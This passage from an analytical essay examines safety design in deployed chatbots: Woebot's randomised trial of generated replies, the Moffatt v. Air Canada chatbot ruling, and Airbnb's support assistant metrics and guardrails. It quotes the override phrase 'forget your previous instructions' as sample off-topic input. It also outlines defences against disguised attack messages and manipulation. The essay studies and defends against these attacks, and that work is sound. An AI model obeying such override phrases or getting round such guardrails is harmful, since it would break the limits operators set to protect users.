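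This is close to CALM with its rephrasing component switched off. If the model misreads a message about loneliness as one about work stress, the user gets the wrong exercise, but a clinician was still involved in producing every sentence of it. Woebot also told users how it had interpreted their message, and they could correct it before the exercise began. Gallagher and Srinivasan state that the company used generated replies only in studies supervised by an ethics board, and Woebot Health still described its product this way in March 2024.

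A separate classifier checked users' messages for signs of danger. In the version that Woebot Health later tested, a user whose message triggered the classifier could open a list of helplines, but had to make the call themselves. Nobody at the company read such messages as they came in, and the company stated that Woebot was not a crisis service.

### The Woebot trial

Woebot Health tested generated replies in a randomised trial in October 2023, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 160 adults in the United States used a cut-down Woebot. A random 81 received a version with generative elements, and the other 79 received a rules-based version with the same features. The trial was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which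 version.

The generative version used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now long obsolete, with several layers of protection around it:

1. The danger classifier read every message first. It looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or for recent acts of this kind. If it found any, the message never reached the language model.
2. A second classifier looked for messages that were off topic, such as gibberish or "forget your previous instructions". Woebot steered these users back to the exercise.
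3. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions. If the model couldn't answer, it was to apologise and repeat its request.
4. Microsoft, which hosted the model, applied its own filter to both the prompt and the reply, looking for content such as hate or self-harm.
5. Code checked that the reply had the right format and contained no word from a banned list.

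Only the fifth layer is a fixed rule. The others depend on a model's judgement or on its obedience.

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and saw no violations. Afterwards, two members of the study team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

The reviewers marked four replies as undesired. Three were in Spanish and went to one user who had written in Spanish. The article counts these as passes in its results but calls them "a guardrail break" in its discussion of limitations. The fourth went to a user who had written only about being hungover. Woebot replied that heavy drinking is a common cause, and that it can go along with fun and "creating memories". Few clinicians would want a mental-health app to send that reply to a stranger who might have a drinking problem, but it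 passed because the 100% success rate measures only whether replies broke any of the four rules.

If the 2,207 replies were independent, finding no failures would put the true failure rate below about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. But the replies came from no more than 81 people, at about 27 each, and one unusual user can trigger several bad replies in a row, as the Spanish speaker did. When people are counted instead of replies, up to 3.6% of users could still encounter a failure.

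The main results for the two versions were as follows.

| Measure | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, on a scale from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Interpretations of a problem that the user confirmed | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Days of use per person | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions per person | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Exchanges per person | 267 | 342 |
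| More comfortable with AI in mental health afterwards | 62% | 66% |

The third row is the most relevant for designing an interpretation layer. Users reported that the generative version got their problem wrong in 2% of cases, compared with 31% for the rules-based version. Some of that gain may come from the wording. In the article's example, a user reports a stressful day and feeling depressed, and the app replies that the stress has left the user feeling down. The user answers "pretty much", which counts as a success, but the reply mostly repeats what the user said, so it would be odd to disagree. A rules-based version that has to name a category is more likely to be wrong.

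Better understanding did not make users more satisfied. The spread of the scores implies a margin of error of about two points either way, so a large difference is unlikely but a small one is still possible. One explanation is that the cut-down app offered only two activities, an exercise on challenging negative thoughts for people who felt bad and a gratitude journal for people who felt good. Interpreting someone's problem more precisely would rarely change which one they were given.

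The generative version was also still mostly scripted. Its 81 users had roughly 21,600 exchanges, so if each contained one reply from Woebot, a model wrote only about one reply in ten. Participants couldn't tell the versions apart. About two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative one, so 66% of the generative group guessed correctly, compared with 34% of the rules-based group.

The trial recorded no serious adverse events, and the researchers traced no adverse events to the app. The danger classifier flagged one or two messages each from 17 of the 81 people in the generative group and 13 of the 78 in the rules-based group. The article doesn't report how many dangerous messages the classifier missed, the most important figure for judging how often a safety rule silently fails to run because a message wasn't flagged. This trial would also have been a poor place to measure misses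 because it excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or an intention to act on them. The classifier also used a narrow definition of danger, which could exclude users who only hinted at it.

Woebot Health itself calls two weeks "a ridiculously short time in psychotherapy". The company says symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups, but the trial was too small to detect a difference. Both groups received some version of Woebot, so symptoms could also have fallen without it. The trial also can't show which of the five layers were responsible for the results, and Campellone and colleagues suggest a study that removes them one at a time. Woebot Health paid for the trial, employed all 15 authors and supplied the reviewers who graded the replies, and the data are confidential.

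The trial is therefore decent evidence that a tightly constrained model can write a small part of a structured conversation without doing anything alarming. It provides little evidence about longer use, people in crisis or a model with more freedom. The generative version was still not available for general use when the article appeared in May 2025, and Woebot Health shut down its app at the end of June.

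### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a wrong answer and no tool call

Tessa and Woebot could only exchange messages with users. As far as anyone knows, the same was true of the chatbot on Air Canada's website, but its mistake still cost the airline money.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page stating that the discount was not available after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

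Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot provides it, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. He also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

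He awarded the payment as compensation for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. He didn't rule that the chatbot had changed the airline's policy, but the effect for Moffatt was much the same, since the damages made up the difference between the two fares.

No gate could have prevented the Air Canada chatbot's false answer, because the chatbot took no action that a gate could check. A gate on refunds would have applied the real policy correctly and refused the money, as Air Canada's staff did. The customer would have learned only then that the chatbot's answer was false, after already spending money because of it.

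A developer can reduce this risk by treating a statement about a price, a deadline or an entitlement as seriously as a tool call. The reply about bereavement fares should come from the same record that the refund rule uses, so that any update applies to both. At Air Canada, two texts about the same policy contradicted each other, which a simple comparison would have revealed.

The decision does not explain what went wrong inside the chatbot. Rivers notes that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The false sentence might have come from a language model, but it could just as well have been a prewritten answer that was wrong from the start or had gone out of date. Business Law Today treats the case as a reminder that companies are liable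 for what their AI tools do, which seems right as a warning but goes beyond the facts the tribunal had.

Moffatt v. Air Canada is also a weak precedent. A tribunal decided it rather than a court, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied partly on the terms of its contract with passengers but never submitted them, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether such terms could protect a company. A company that did submit its terms might do better.

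### Airbnb's support assistant: which problems count?

Airbnb has published more figures about a deployed agent than most companies have. Its support assistant lets users cancel reservations or change their dates in the chat, according to an Airbnb letter quoted by ShortTermRentalz.

The most prominent figure for Airbnb's assistant is the share of problems it resolves without a human, but the problems counted have changed over time. Airbnb's letter for the third quarter of 2025 reported that the assistant had reduced people's need to contact a human agent by around 15% in the United States. For the fourth quarter, Airbnb instead reported that the assistant resolved about a third of all issues without an agent when users messaged it. For the first quarter of 2026, Airbnb (2026) put the share at over 40%, again counting only guests who contacted support through the assistant. Customer Experience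 Dive reports that the share in the second quarter was nearly 45% of the inquiries that started with the assistant. Fortune (2026) left out that condition and reported 45% of user inquiries.

The third-quarter figure was about 40%, which looks like a decline. It isn't, because it covers a larger group. Analysts cited in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) describe it as 40% of all support issues, up from 33% in the quarter before. For the second quarter there are therefore two figures, 45% of the inquiries that began with the assistant and 33% of everything. If both count the same kind of problem, and the assistant resolved only what began with it, then

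33% / 45% ≈ 73%

of all support issues began with the assistant that quarter. The remaining 27% or so presumably went to people by another route. A company that compares its own agent with "Airbnb's 45%" should first check whether its own figure leaves those out.

The cause of the savings is also open to interpretation. Airbnb's support costs per booking in the third quarter were over 17% lower than a year earlier. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Airbnb accélère sa croissance et renforce ses investissements dans l'IA* (2026), Airbnb attributes this partly to the assistant. Analysts in Morningstar say AI accounts for most of it.

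None of these figures measures how often the assistant is wrong. Depending on how Airbnb counts, "resolved without a human agent" may include guests who gave up as well as guests who got the right refund. If 400 of 1,000 reported problems count as resolved, the published share is 40% whether the assistant cancelled the wrong reservation in none of those cases or in ten. To judge the assistant, an outsider would need to know how many of its cancellations guests later disputed, and how many guests with a "resolved" problem had to contact support again. The share of refusals that a human later overturned would give some idea of over-blocking.

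The assistant now works in more than 50 languages, and Airbnb plans to extend it to voice calls in the United States. Tests of other agents have found large differences in performance between languages and many errors from misheard names, so separate figures for each language and for calls would be much more informative than the overall share.

ZenML's *Evolving a Conversational AI Platform for Production LLM Applications*, a vendor's summary of an Airbnb engineering post, describes a platform that combines fixed workflows with language models so that Airbnb keeps control of sensitive operations. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* points out that finding information, reasoning, calling tools and writing the reply can each fail independently, which is another reason to distrust a single success rate.

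The fullest account of the support assistant's guardrails is the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk by Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng, *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026). Fixed code first removes unusual encodings and other tricks that attackers use to disguise messages. Trained classifiers then check both the user's message and the agent's draft reply for harmful content and attempts to manipulate the model. The system also deletes blocked messages from the conversation history, because the model would otherwise read them again on the next turn and might still be influenced by them. When a new kind of attack appears, the team can respond at once with a list of blocked text patterns, then with a new prompt for a model, and later with a trained classifier.

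Before these guardrails could block anything, the team ran them in the background on real traffic and recorded what the guardrails would have done. The team found that one configuration would have blocked legitimate user messages. Tessa's operators could have tested the new question-and-answer feature the same way, with clinicians reading its answers before users did.

The QCon San Francisco abstract covers attacks and harmful content but gives no error rates. The classifiers it describes would not flag an assistant that misread a polite request for new dates as a cancellation.
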